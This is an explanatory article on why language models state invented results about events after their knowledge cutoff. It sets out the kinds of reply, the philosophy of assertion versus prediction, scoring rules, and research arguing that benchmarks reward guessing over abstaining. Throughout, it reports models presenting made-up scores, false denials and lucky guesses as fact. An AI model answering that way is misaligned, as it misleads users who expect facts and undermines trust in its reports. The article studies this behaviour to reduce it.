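# Confabulated answers about events after a language model's knowledge cutoff

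## What a model can and cannot know about later events

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developer builds it from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, that ends at some date. When people ask about elections, matches or product launches after that date, the model sometimes replies that it cannot know, sometimes offers a guess and labels it as one, and sometimes makes a specific claim that it has no information to support but states as known fact. The last kind of reply is a confabulated answer.

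### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of repetitions, those numbers hold much of what the text contained, but the model keeps no copy of the documents to consult. If thousands of pages report that France won the 2018 World Cup, the model comes to assign "France" a high probability in sentences about the winner. For a match that had not been played when the text was written, training can at most lead the model to assign some results a higher probability than others.

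This first stage produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given the opening of a match report, it will write the rest, including a score. In a second stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining and post-training have different effects on even a simple matter like the date. They gave 13 base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and noted the year at which the most likely next verb changed from past tense to present or future. On average, that year fell within about 10 months of the end of the training text. But when the researchers prompted two of these base models to name the current year, the answers were years too early and varied with the wording of the prompt.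 After the first step of post-training, both models named 2023, the right year for their data, on every prompt.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A post-cutoff event is one whose outcome was settled only after that date. Developers seldom update a finished model because retraining is expensive and training it on new text can damage what it learned before. Its knowledge therefore becomes more out of date the longer it stays in use. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released on September 1, 2026. The same page gives a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model on sale at the time. An event in the spring of 2026 therefore came before Fable 5.1's cutoff but more than a year after Haiku 4.5's.

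A model's knowledge becomes sparser well before its cutoff. For this reason, Anthropic gives some models two dates. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text through July 2025 but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. Part of the explanation is that people keep writing about an event for years, so little has been written about the most recent events when the training text is collected. *Are LLMs Prescient?*, a 2024 paper that tested models on daily news, found that every model's accuracy fell faster after about September 2021. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that common training collections hold more text from before that date than from after it.

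New training sets also contain old text, so a model trained on text from 2023 can still lean toward information from years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched the training sets of several open models for versions of Wikipedia articles. RedPajama included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the set were earlier versions that had come in through general web crawls. The resulting model was best at predicting Wikipedia text from mid-2019.

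For a commercial model, whose training text is secret, researchers have to infer the same thing from its answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The researchers suggest that the middle stretch reflects a later, more selective phase of training. That may be right, but the score also falls when a model declines to answer, so caution could explain some of the first drop. The explanation is also in doubt because eleven models from nine developers show their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the supply of web text or the questions themselves.

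For these reasons, the cutoff date a developer states is only approximate. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI states July 2024, the test by Pęzik and colleagues puts the drop at September 2023, and the model's answer when asked is September 2021. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) add in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that some developers may count only the main training text, so post-training material can add small amounts of later information. The only firm upper limit is the model's release date.

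A model can also lack knowledge of events before its cutoff. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial, describes models' knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche", and the training text may not include the score of a village match from 2015. Later events are still the cleaner case to study, because a researcher can rarely rule out that some page mentioned the village score, while an unpredictable result from well after the cutoff could not have been in the training text.

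### How later facts can still reach a model

Many chatbots can search the web. The system sends a query and adds the pages it finds to the text the model is continuing, without changing the model's internal numbers. Search can therefore supply later facts only if the system uses it. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, the model decides whether to search, and "typically" does so when the tool is on and a question goes beyond its cutoff. If the programmer has left the tool out, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. Even when the tool is available, Pęzik and colleagues note, a model may fail to treat a question as one that depends on the date, or the search may return incomplete information.

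A developer can also write later facts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 describes a suspension of access that ended on July 1, 2026, after the model's training text ended. It instructs the model to confirm the suspension if asked and not to deny it. Someone at the company evidently thought the model might deny the suspension without this notice.

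### Five replies to one question

Suppose that a model's training text ends in June 2026 and that search is off. A user asks who won the cup final of October 2026 between two imaginary football clubs, Harwick and Dunmere. Dunmere won 2–1. The model might give any of these replies:

| Reply | What it is | Confabulated? |
|---|---|---|
| "Harwick won 3–1, with two goals in the last ten minutes." | Invented result | Yes |
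| "Harwick and Dunmere did not play a final in October 2026." | False denial | Yes |
| "I have no information about that match. Dunmere had the stronger squad in June, so I would give them about a 60% chance." | Labeled speculation | No |
| "I don't know who won. My information ends before October 2026." | Abstention | No |
| "Dunmere won 2–1." | Lucky guess stated as fact | Yes |

An invented result for a match played after the cutoff is the clearest case of confabulation. Mentioning late goals makes the answer sound like a memory of the match, but the model has no more basis for the goals than for the score.

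A false denial is a confabulated answer that a real post-cutoff event did not happen. It can look like modesty because it resembles an abstention, in which the model declines to answer (some studies call this a refusal). "I have no record of that final" is a true statement about the model's own information, whereas "They did not play" is a claim about what happened in October, a month about which the model has no information. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes the same distinction, instructing the model to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it cannot check by searching.

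Real replies can fall between the two. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. The model replied that there was "no public record" of a specific meeting, and added that details would need checking with reliable news sources. The advice to check was sensible, but the claim about the public record was false, because the two presidents had met that November.

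Abstention and labeled speculation both make clear that the model lacks the information, but the speculation is more useful to someone who wants a forecast. The only reason it doesn't count as confabulation is that the reader can see it is a guess. Putting "probably" in front of an invented score would be a much weaker reason to exempt it.

A correct guess is still a confabulated answer if the model states it as fact without information to support it. Pęzik and colleagues give a real example, the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. There were two possible winners, so a model with no information could name the right one half the time. If correctness settled the matter, the same reply, produced in the same way, would count as knowledge if one player won and as confabulation if the other did. A user who sees only the confident answer cannot tell whether it was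 a guess. A test that only compares answers with the true outcome cannot detect this either, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and undercounts confabulated answers.

Even a careful investigator can find it hard to tell whether a model knew an answer or guessed it correctly. When Paleka and colleagues changed the system prompt to tell GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly gave November 15 and San Francisco as the date and place of the Biden–Xi meeting. The answer suggests knowledge from beyond the stated cutoff, but the press had already been discussing a possible November visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the most likely day.

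### Facts that have gone out of date

A different error is to repeat something that was true at the cutoff but has since changed. A model asked who holds an office may name the person who held it when the training text ended, even though a successor has taken over. This outdated answer may do as much harm as an invented one, but it is based on information that was once correct.

Such errors are easy to miss because the question may not mention any recent event. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter needed intervention. Its answer relied on older, laxer American thresholds, expressed no uncertainty, and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its biological limit in February 2024. Cheng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who asks for tax advice and gets an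 earlier year's rules.

Outdated answers and invented ones also need different remedies. Adding a date, as in "as of June 2026, the minister was …", makes an answer about an office-holder acceptable, but it cannot fix an invented match score. Anthropic therefore gives Claude Fable 5.1 separate instructions for the two cases. For matters such as current office-holders, the model should give its latest information and note that it may be outdated. For events that may have happened after the cutoff, it should reply that it often cannot know either way.

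A reply that someone "is still alive" can be both an outdated fact and a false denial. The boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the date of his death, replies that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025". They call this a reasonable statement given the training data, and it is partly an outdated fact, because every page the model learned from described a living man. But the reply is also a false denial, because it rejects the question's premise that Foreman had died and makes a claim about a year the training text did not cover. It would have been accurate to say that he was alive when the model's information ended.

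### Why "confabulation" as well as "hallucination"

Invented output is more commonly called "hallucination", but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object that this term now covers too many different things, including misconceptions repeated from training text and systematic errors in reasoning. They reserve "confabulation", a word neurologists use for patients who fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random number that seeds the choice of words. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though its instructions were identical.

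Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation is too narrow for questions about later events. They detect confabulation by asking a question several times and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. This method would catch a model that named Harwick as the winner in one run and Dunmere in the next, but it would miss a model that named the favorite every time with no more information about the match. A 2026 paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, defines confabulation more widely, as producing an answer "despite lacking sufficient knowledge to support it". The paper still predicts that such answers will vary from run to run. For an event after the cutoff, an answer given without that knowledge is a confabulation whether the model invents a new score each time or repeats the same one.

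## How an invented answer differs from honest speculation

When a model whose information ends in June is asked about a later contest, it has the same evidence for answering "Dunmere won" as for answering "I'd guess that Dunmere won." Readers will assume it has more evidence if it gives the first answer. Philosophers have studied this difference in human speech, mostly by asking what rules a speaker must follow to make a claim properly. Much of their work applies to chatbots too, because users take a flat statement as a report of fact whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

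### Asserting and predicting

An assertion is a speech act in which "something is claimed to hold", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007). The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that one rule defines it: speakers must assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes his comparison with commands, in which someone who asserts without knowing lacks the authority to do so, like a person who gives orders without being in charge. If speakers generally follow this knowledge norm, a listener who hears "Dunmere won" can infer both that Dunmere won and that the speaker knows it.

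A prediction does not imply that the speaker knows the answer. Benton and Turri (2013), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, give the example of someone who is asked for a prediction before a close election and answers "Obama will win". It would be odd to reply "How do you know?", because everyone understands that the speaker doesn't, but "Why do you think that?" is still a fair question.

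Benton and Turri argue that people can predict past events as well as future ones. Cosmologists predict that the early universe was very hot, and people who know that a ball game is over, but not who won, can sensibly say "I predict that Boston won". A prediction also doesn't have to be about what the speaker will later find out, as one might claim about the ball game. Suppose that the astronomer Edwin Hubble had predicted, while dying, that the Nobel committee would open its physics prize to astronomers. The committee later did, so his prediction would have been correct even though he never found out.

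Another of their cases closely resembles a language model's position. Two fans know that Vancouver plays Boston this week but have forgotten whether the game was yesterday or is later today. One of them says, "My prediction: Vancouver wins." The prediction is about the game, whichever day it falls on. Similarly, a model without access to the date cannot tell whether October 2026 has passed, but it can still forecast the October final if it makes clear that it is forecasting.

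Benton and Turri propose that what matters is the speaker's evidence. One may predict something if one properly expects it, which roughly means that the evidence makes it more likely than not. They place predictions on a scale with weaker and stronger claims:

| Kind of claim | What the speaker needs | Credit if right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | No evidence | None | "I have no idea, but I'll guess Dunmere." |
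| Prediction | Evidence that makes it more likely than not | Partial | "I predict that Dunmere won." |
| Assertion | Knowledge | Full | "Dunmere won." |
| Guarantee | Knowing that one knows | Full, with a bonus | "I guarantee that Dunmere won." |

A confabulated answer states a claim as fact, although the model's evidence supports at best a prediction and often only a guess.

Many philosophers reject the knowledge norm. Kvanvig argues against it in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, and others hold that belief is enough. Turri writes in *Objections and Replies* that probably the most popular objection concerns speakers who have good reason to believe what they say but do not know it. For example, a fan might read a misprint in a reliable newspaper and tell a friend that Harwick won. The fan does not know this, but it seems harsh to call the claim improper.

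This objection helps defend a model that names last year's minister, since its training text once supported that answer. It doesn't help defend an invented score, which no source supports, not even a mistaken one. The dispute matters more when the model claims only that the favorite won. Among fans who have all missed the match, "Dunmere won, obviously" may pass as an opinion, and a philosopher who thinks a fairly weak belief is enough for an assertion could accept it. But a chatbot's user has asked for the result and may not realize that the model has no information about the match either.

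### Five checks on a reply

These distinctions suggest checking the tense of a reply about a recent event, its grounds, and whether it gives a probability, admits the cutoff, or includes details that only a witness could have.

Tense is the least reliable of these signs. "Dunmere won" looks like a report, but "I predict that Dunmere won" is an honest forecast, even though it also uses the past tense. The present tense can express either a forecast or a report. Benton and Turri note that someone asked about next week's playoffs can make a prediction by answering "Boston wins the series in five games." In a newspaper headline, nearly the same words would announce a result.

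A reader can check the grounds for an answer by asking "How do you know?" and seeing whether the reply gives a reason that the model could have had. If the model's information ends in June, "Dunmere had the stronger squad in June" is such a reason, and the reader can look it up. "According to match reports" is not, unless the system has searched the web. The reason may itself be invented. A claim that Harwick's goalkeeper broke a wrist in September, for example, could not come from information that ends in June.

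Stating a forecast as a probability makes it hard to mistake for a report of the result, because nobody who had seen the final would say Dunmere had a 60% chance of having won it. Probabilities also let readers compare many forecasts with what happened. "Probably" is vaguer, and people also use it for things they dimly remember.

Admitting the cutoff helps only if the answer connects it to the claim. A reader who sees "My information ends in June 2026, so this is a forecast" knows to treat what follows as a prediction. "As of my last update in June 2026, Harwick won the October final" also mentions the cutoff, but makes no sense because nothing written by June could contain the result.

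Witness details, such as the minute of a goal, the size of the crowd or what the manager said afterwards, are the clearest warning sign that an answer is invented. No information about the two teams in June could support them. But some details, such as the venue and the date, are public in advance, which may explain GPT-4o's correct answer about the Biden–Xi meeting.

A reply can admit the knowledge cutoff and still be a confabulated answer. For example, a model might write, "I can't know about events after June 2026. Harwick won the final 3–1, with two late goals." This reply would pass a test that checked only for an admission of the cutoff. But the second sentence reports a match about which the model has no information, and a user may skip the first as routine small print.

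A fabricated score is harder to judge when it is hedged. "I believe it finished 3–1 to Harwick" sounds like a faint memory, but the model has no memory of the match. OpenAI (2025) discusses a similar case in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The case involves an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of text. A model may remember the hash of "hello" because it appears all over the web, but OpenAI assumes that the model has not memorized the hash of "gremlin". If the model replies "I believe it's" and adds a wrong string, it violates the guidance, and giving the wrong string with no hedge is worse. A guess at 32 characters has practically no chance of being right, so even "I believe" expresses too much confidence.

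Football scores are easier to guess than hashes, so a model asked about a match played after its cutoff could fairly reply, "I have no result for this match. If you want a guess at the score, 2–1 is a common one." This makes clear that the guess comes from general knowledge about football, whereas "I believe it was 2–1" suggests that the model partly remembers the match.

Fiction is not confabulation, even though it fails almost every check. If a novelist asks for a report of an imaginary final, the model should invent the late goals and the manager's remarks. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and explains that inventing them is not lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The checks therefore apply only when the user expects facts. A request to "write a news report about the October final" is ambiguous,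 because the user may want a writing sample or think the model knows the result. A line stating that the score is invented would prevent confusion for the user and for anyone who later sees the report without the request.

### The cost of false certainty

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

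Suppose that Dunmere really has a 60% chance of winning. A model that states flatly that Dunmere won is in effect giving a probability of 100%. It scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its expected score is

0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

A model that gives 60% has an expected score of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

More generally, if the true probability is *p* and the model gives *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the match itself and doesn't depend on *q*. The second term is the penalty for giving a probability other than *p*, which is 0.4², or 0.16, for the model that answers with certainty.

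A model that knew nothing about either team could give each a 50% chance of winning and expect a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Knowing that Dunmere is stronger and has a 60% chance improves the expected score by only 0.01, to 0.24, but stating as fact that Dunmere won worsens it by 0.16, to 0.40. A test that counts only correct winners would miss this difference, because "Dunmere won" and "Dunmere, 60%" both pick the same team.

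Adding details makes things worse. Take the reply "Dunmere won 3–2, and their captain scored the winning goal". Suppose that Dunmere has a 60% chance of winning, that a Dunmere win has a 5% chance of finishing 3–2, and that the captain then has a 20% chance of having scored the winner. The probability that the whole reply is true is

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.006,

or six in a thousand. Yet the score and the scorer make it look more like a real report than "Dunmere won" does.

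Under Benton and Turri's rule, the model may also predict that Dunmere will win, since that is more likely than not, but it can only guess that Dunmere will win 3–2, which has a probability of 3%. Benton and Turri acknowledge that people use the word more loosely when they speak of "predicting" the champion before a tournament with more than 64 teams, where no team may have even a 50% chance. They are unsure whether that is a prediction or just a guess.

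Their rule has a problem that matters for longer replies. Each face of a fair die is unlikely to come up, so the rule allows someone to predict that the next throw will not be a 1, that it will not be a 2, and so on up to 6. These predictions cannot all be true. Benton and Turri acknowledge the problem and reply that theories of knowledge and belief face it too. A paragraph of forecasts can have a milder version of it. If a model makes five independent, honest predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%, so the paragraph as a whole is probably false.

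### What developers ask of their models

The causes of uncertainty listed in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec include information that is out of date because of the knowledge cutoff and predictions of inherently uncertain outcomes. A question about an event after the cutoff involves both, because the event has already happened but the model can only predict how it turned out. OpenAI asks the model to express doubt more clearly when it is less sure and when a mistake could do more harm.

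The same section ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for questions about established facts but fits forecasts less well. It puts a lucky guess stated as fact first, even though the model had no grounds for its confidence. When a forecaster gives well-judged odds of 60%, the favoured outcome will still fail to happen four times in ten, and the ranking puts each of those forecasts below no answer. OpenAI adds that the ranking should not stop models from expressing uncertainty.

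OpenAI also tells models to express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them. This suits conversation, but it leaves out the probability, which is the most informative part of a forecast. "I think Dunmere won" could mean 55% or 90%, and a reader could also mistake it for something the model remembers. A user who wants a forecast needs to ask for a number.

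In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises are especially hard to handle when they concern events after the cutoff. A question about the October final assumes that the final took place, and a model whose information ends in June can neither confirm this nor safely correct it. If the model treats the premise as false only because its training text doesn't mention the match, it produces a false denial.

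The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and judges the two "philosophically and practically similar" overall.

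Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Anthropic's system prompts add more specific rules for events after the knowledge cutoff.

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may behave differently. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

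### Matching the words to the uncertainty

A model can learn to write "I think" without being any less sure of the claims that follow. A faithful hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, expressing strong doubt where the model has little information and mild doubt where it has more. Faithfulness differs from calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the answers are right. A model might faithfully report 90% confidence in forecasts that come true only half the time.

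To test for faithfulness, a researcher needs a measure of the model's uncertainty besides its wording. One option is to ask the same question many times, as Farquhar and colleagues did to detect arbitrary answers. If a model gives the score as 2–1, 3–1, 1–0 and 2–0 in four runs, and states it as fact each time, its confident wording does not match the variation in its answers.

This method is less useful for a question with a clear favorite. A model that gives Dunmere a 60% chance should name Dunmere every time someone asks for the likelier winner. Twenty identical answers in twenty runs would then look like near-certainty, and an honest estimate of "about 60%" would look too cautious. The researcher would have to ask for a probability or examine the probabilities that the model assigns to each team's name. Those name probabilities can also reflect how often a name appears in the training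 text.

### Whether to decline or to forecast

One reason to abstain is that hedges get lost. A user may copy "Dunmere won" into an email and leave out "I'd guess that", and the next reader can't tell it was a guess. "I don't know" contains no result to copy. Another reason is that a better answer is often available. If a match is already over, a search will usually find the score, which is much more useful than even a well-calibrated forecast. OpenAI accepts that language models will always hallucinate to some extent and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, wants them to use outside tools, ask for help or stop responding instead of guessing.

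Supporters of labeled forecasts can reply that "I don't know" may withhold useful information. Benton and Turri suggest that speakers should make the strongest claim their evidence permits. A model with good reasons to favor Dunmere can give a labeled forecast instead of declining to answer. The forecast is most useful when the user can't search or the event hasn't happened yet. A blanket rule against forecasting would also stop the model from answering questions about next year's prices or elections, where nobody can offer more than a forecast.

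OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle whether to answer, because it puts the outcomes in order without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose a correct hedged answer is better than no answer by *a*, and a wrong one is worse by *b*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, it is worth giving only if *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. A forecast of the winner with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving if a wrong answer does less than one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. A forecast of a 3–2 score with a 3% chance is worth giving only if the harm is less than about 1/32 of the benefit.

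The harm a wrong answer could do therefore matters as much as the chance that it is wrong. If a user is chatting about football, a wrong pick does little harm, and a forecast of the winner is useful. If the user is about to pay out on a bet, the model should decline to name a winner and direct the user to the official result. The model has little reason to volunteer a score in either case.

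## Why training leads a model to answer anyway

A model with no information about the October final could reply "I don't know", but models often invent a result instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer one widely discussed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that the first stage of training makes a base model write falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, and that these falsehoods survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. They do not discuss events after the knowledge cutoff, so applying their argument to such events extends it.

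### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues start their argument from a task that is easier than writing, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A program receives a statement, such as one giving somebody's birthday, and must label it valid or an error. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can attempt this task because it assigns every statement a probability. It labels a statement valid if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors.

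A model that wrote only true statements, in the same proportions as the training text, would also be good at this labeling. A model that labels badly must therefore write falsehoods, and the theorem puts a lower limit on how many:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labeling − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* is the number of plausible errors. The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements it would label valid with the share of real text those statements make up. Training on text prediction pushes *δ* toward zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

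Suppose a model knows nothing about a woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the true one. Since true statements make up half of the test, its labeling error is 50%. With *V*/*E* at 1/364 and *δ* at zero, the theorem gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual writing error is practically the same, because 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

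The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad sources cannot be the whole explanation for invented facts. Kalai and colleagues also asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

### Facts that appear once or never

How often a base model should make such errors depends on how many facts its training text left out. These can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of obituaries appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further obituaries will probably be new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts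 wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't account for questions or for "I don't know" as a reply.

The exact bound is lower than 20%, because it subtracts *δ*, 2/*E* and a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If *δ* is zero, the bound is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

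Models seldom make errors on facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries. Publications are an exception. Models often invent references, even though a typical article appears in many reference lists. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would.

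### Extending the argument past the cutoff

The result of the October final is like a birthday that no page mentions, because it can't be determined from anything written by June. A model that cannot tell the true score from the false ones, and spreads its probability over all of them, will usually write a false one. This part of the argument applies to events after the cutoff, but the percentages don't, because the theorem assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, and that text doesn't cover October. Counting the facts mentioned only once in text up to June can't show how many new events will happen in October. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch, called distribution shift, as an additional source of error, but give no bound for it.

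Match results are also less arbitrary than birthdays. The result about once-mentioned facts assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but a model that always names a 60% favorite is wrong only 40% of the time. For a question with two possible answers, the main theorem gives no useful limit. The theorem subtracts *V*/*E* from twice the labeling error. Here *V*/*E* is at least 1 and the labeling error is about 50%, so the limit is about zero at most. The theory is therefore more useful for exact scores and vote counts than for winners.

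Even a perfectly calibrated base model would produce confabulated answers. Suppose it has to continue the sentence "The winner of the October final was", and gives Dunmere a probability of 60% and Harwick 40%. In ten runs it will name Dunmere about six times and Harwick about four. Each completed sentence states a result as fact, because the model's uncertainty is in the probabilities, which the reader doesn't see.

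In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) builds his theory around the mismatch between past and future. In a "closed world", where new cases resemble the training data, more data can reduce errors to a low level. In an "open world", the future may break the old patterns, so wrong generalizations are unavoidable. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of the turkey that expects its usual meal on the day of its slaughter. The theory describes failed forecasts well, such as predicting a win for a favorite that then loses. It fits an invented score less well, because it concerns answers that a person could have inferred, and nobody could have inferred a 3–1 result with two late goals.

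### What the question takes for granted

"Who won the 2030 final?" presupposes that the final took place and someone won it. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) says that a question has a presupposition if it assumes a fact without giving evidence for it. One of its examples is "When did the CEO admit the fraud?", which assumes both a fraud and an admission. "Who do you think will win the 2030 final?" assumes much less and openly asks for a forecast.

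Most research on the subject concerns false assumptions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), for example, examines whether a model's tendency to accept them depends on the words that introduce the assumption, the surrounding sentence and the likelihood of the scenario. But the assumptions in questions about recent events are usually true, since people tend to ask about events that took place. Training a model to reject every unfamiliar premise would therefore make it wrongly deny more of these events.

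A question in the past tense also prompts a kind of text the model has seen thousands of times. A match report has a score, scorers, a turning point and a remark from the manager, and an election story has a winner, a margin and a concession. A model can fill in each of these details with something typical, even if it has no information about the event.

van Adrichem and colleagues found some evidence that the name of an event can be enough to bring on this retrospective style. Their models had shifted from past to present tense when the opening words contained a late enough year. In a further experiment, they gave four models 29 openings that named events from 2010 to 2028 instead of years, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The shift disappeared. The past tense dominated even for events still to come, and more strongly in models that had gone through supervised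 fine-tuning, an early step of post-training, than in their base versions. The researchers measured only the tense of a verb, not whether the models went on to invent a result, and "During …, there" is a phrase that people mostly use in looking back. A more direct test of presupposition would ask about the same post-cutoff events in several ways ("who won", "who will win", "did the final take place") and count the invented results.

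An invented report may not contain the model's best forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a model that has never seen text from the future may have no tendency to predict it. The paper tentatively suggests, from a few trials, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. A model that did so might, for example, give a score in which the underdog won because that made a good story.

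### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it lacks an answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and one with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

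Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) "I don't know" always scores 0. The table adds two guesses about the October final, that Dunmere won (60%) and that Dunmere won 3–2 (3%).

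| Threshold | Cost of an error | 30% guess | "Dunmere won" | "Dunmere won 3–2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | −2.88 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −8.70 |

Unlike the Brier score, which grades a stated probability, this method grades the decision to answer. It has scores only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it is unclear how to grade a reply like "I'd guess Dunmere, at about 60%". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests should eventually handle such replies.

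In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues show how ordinary grading can favor the less reliable model. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but its lead came from its readiness to guess. When the researchers told both models that abstaining earned nothing and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

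The same researchers also told four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how they would be scored. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

These results concern settled facts, and the ten benchmarks mostly test mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. The grading argument can explain an invented match result only if a habit of guessing on exam questions carries over to questions about news. That is plausible, but the SimpleQA figures don't test it.

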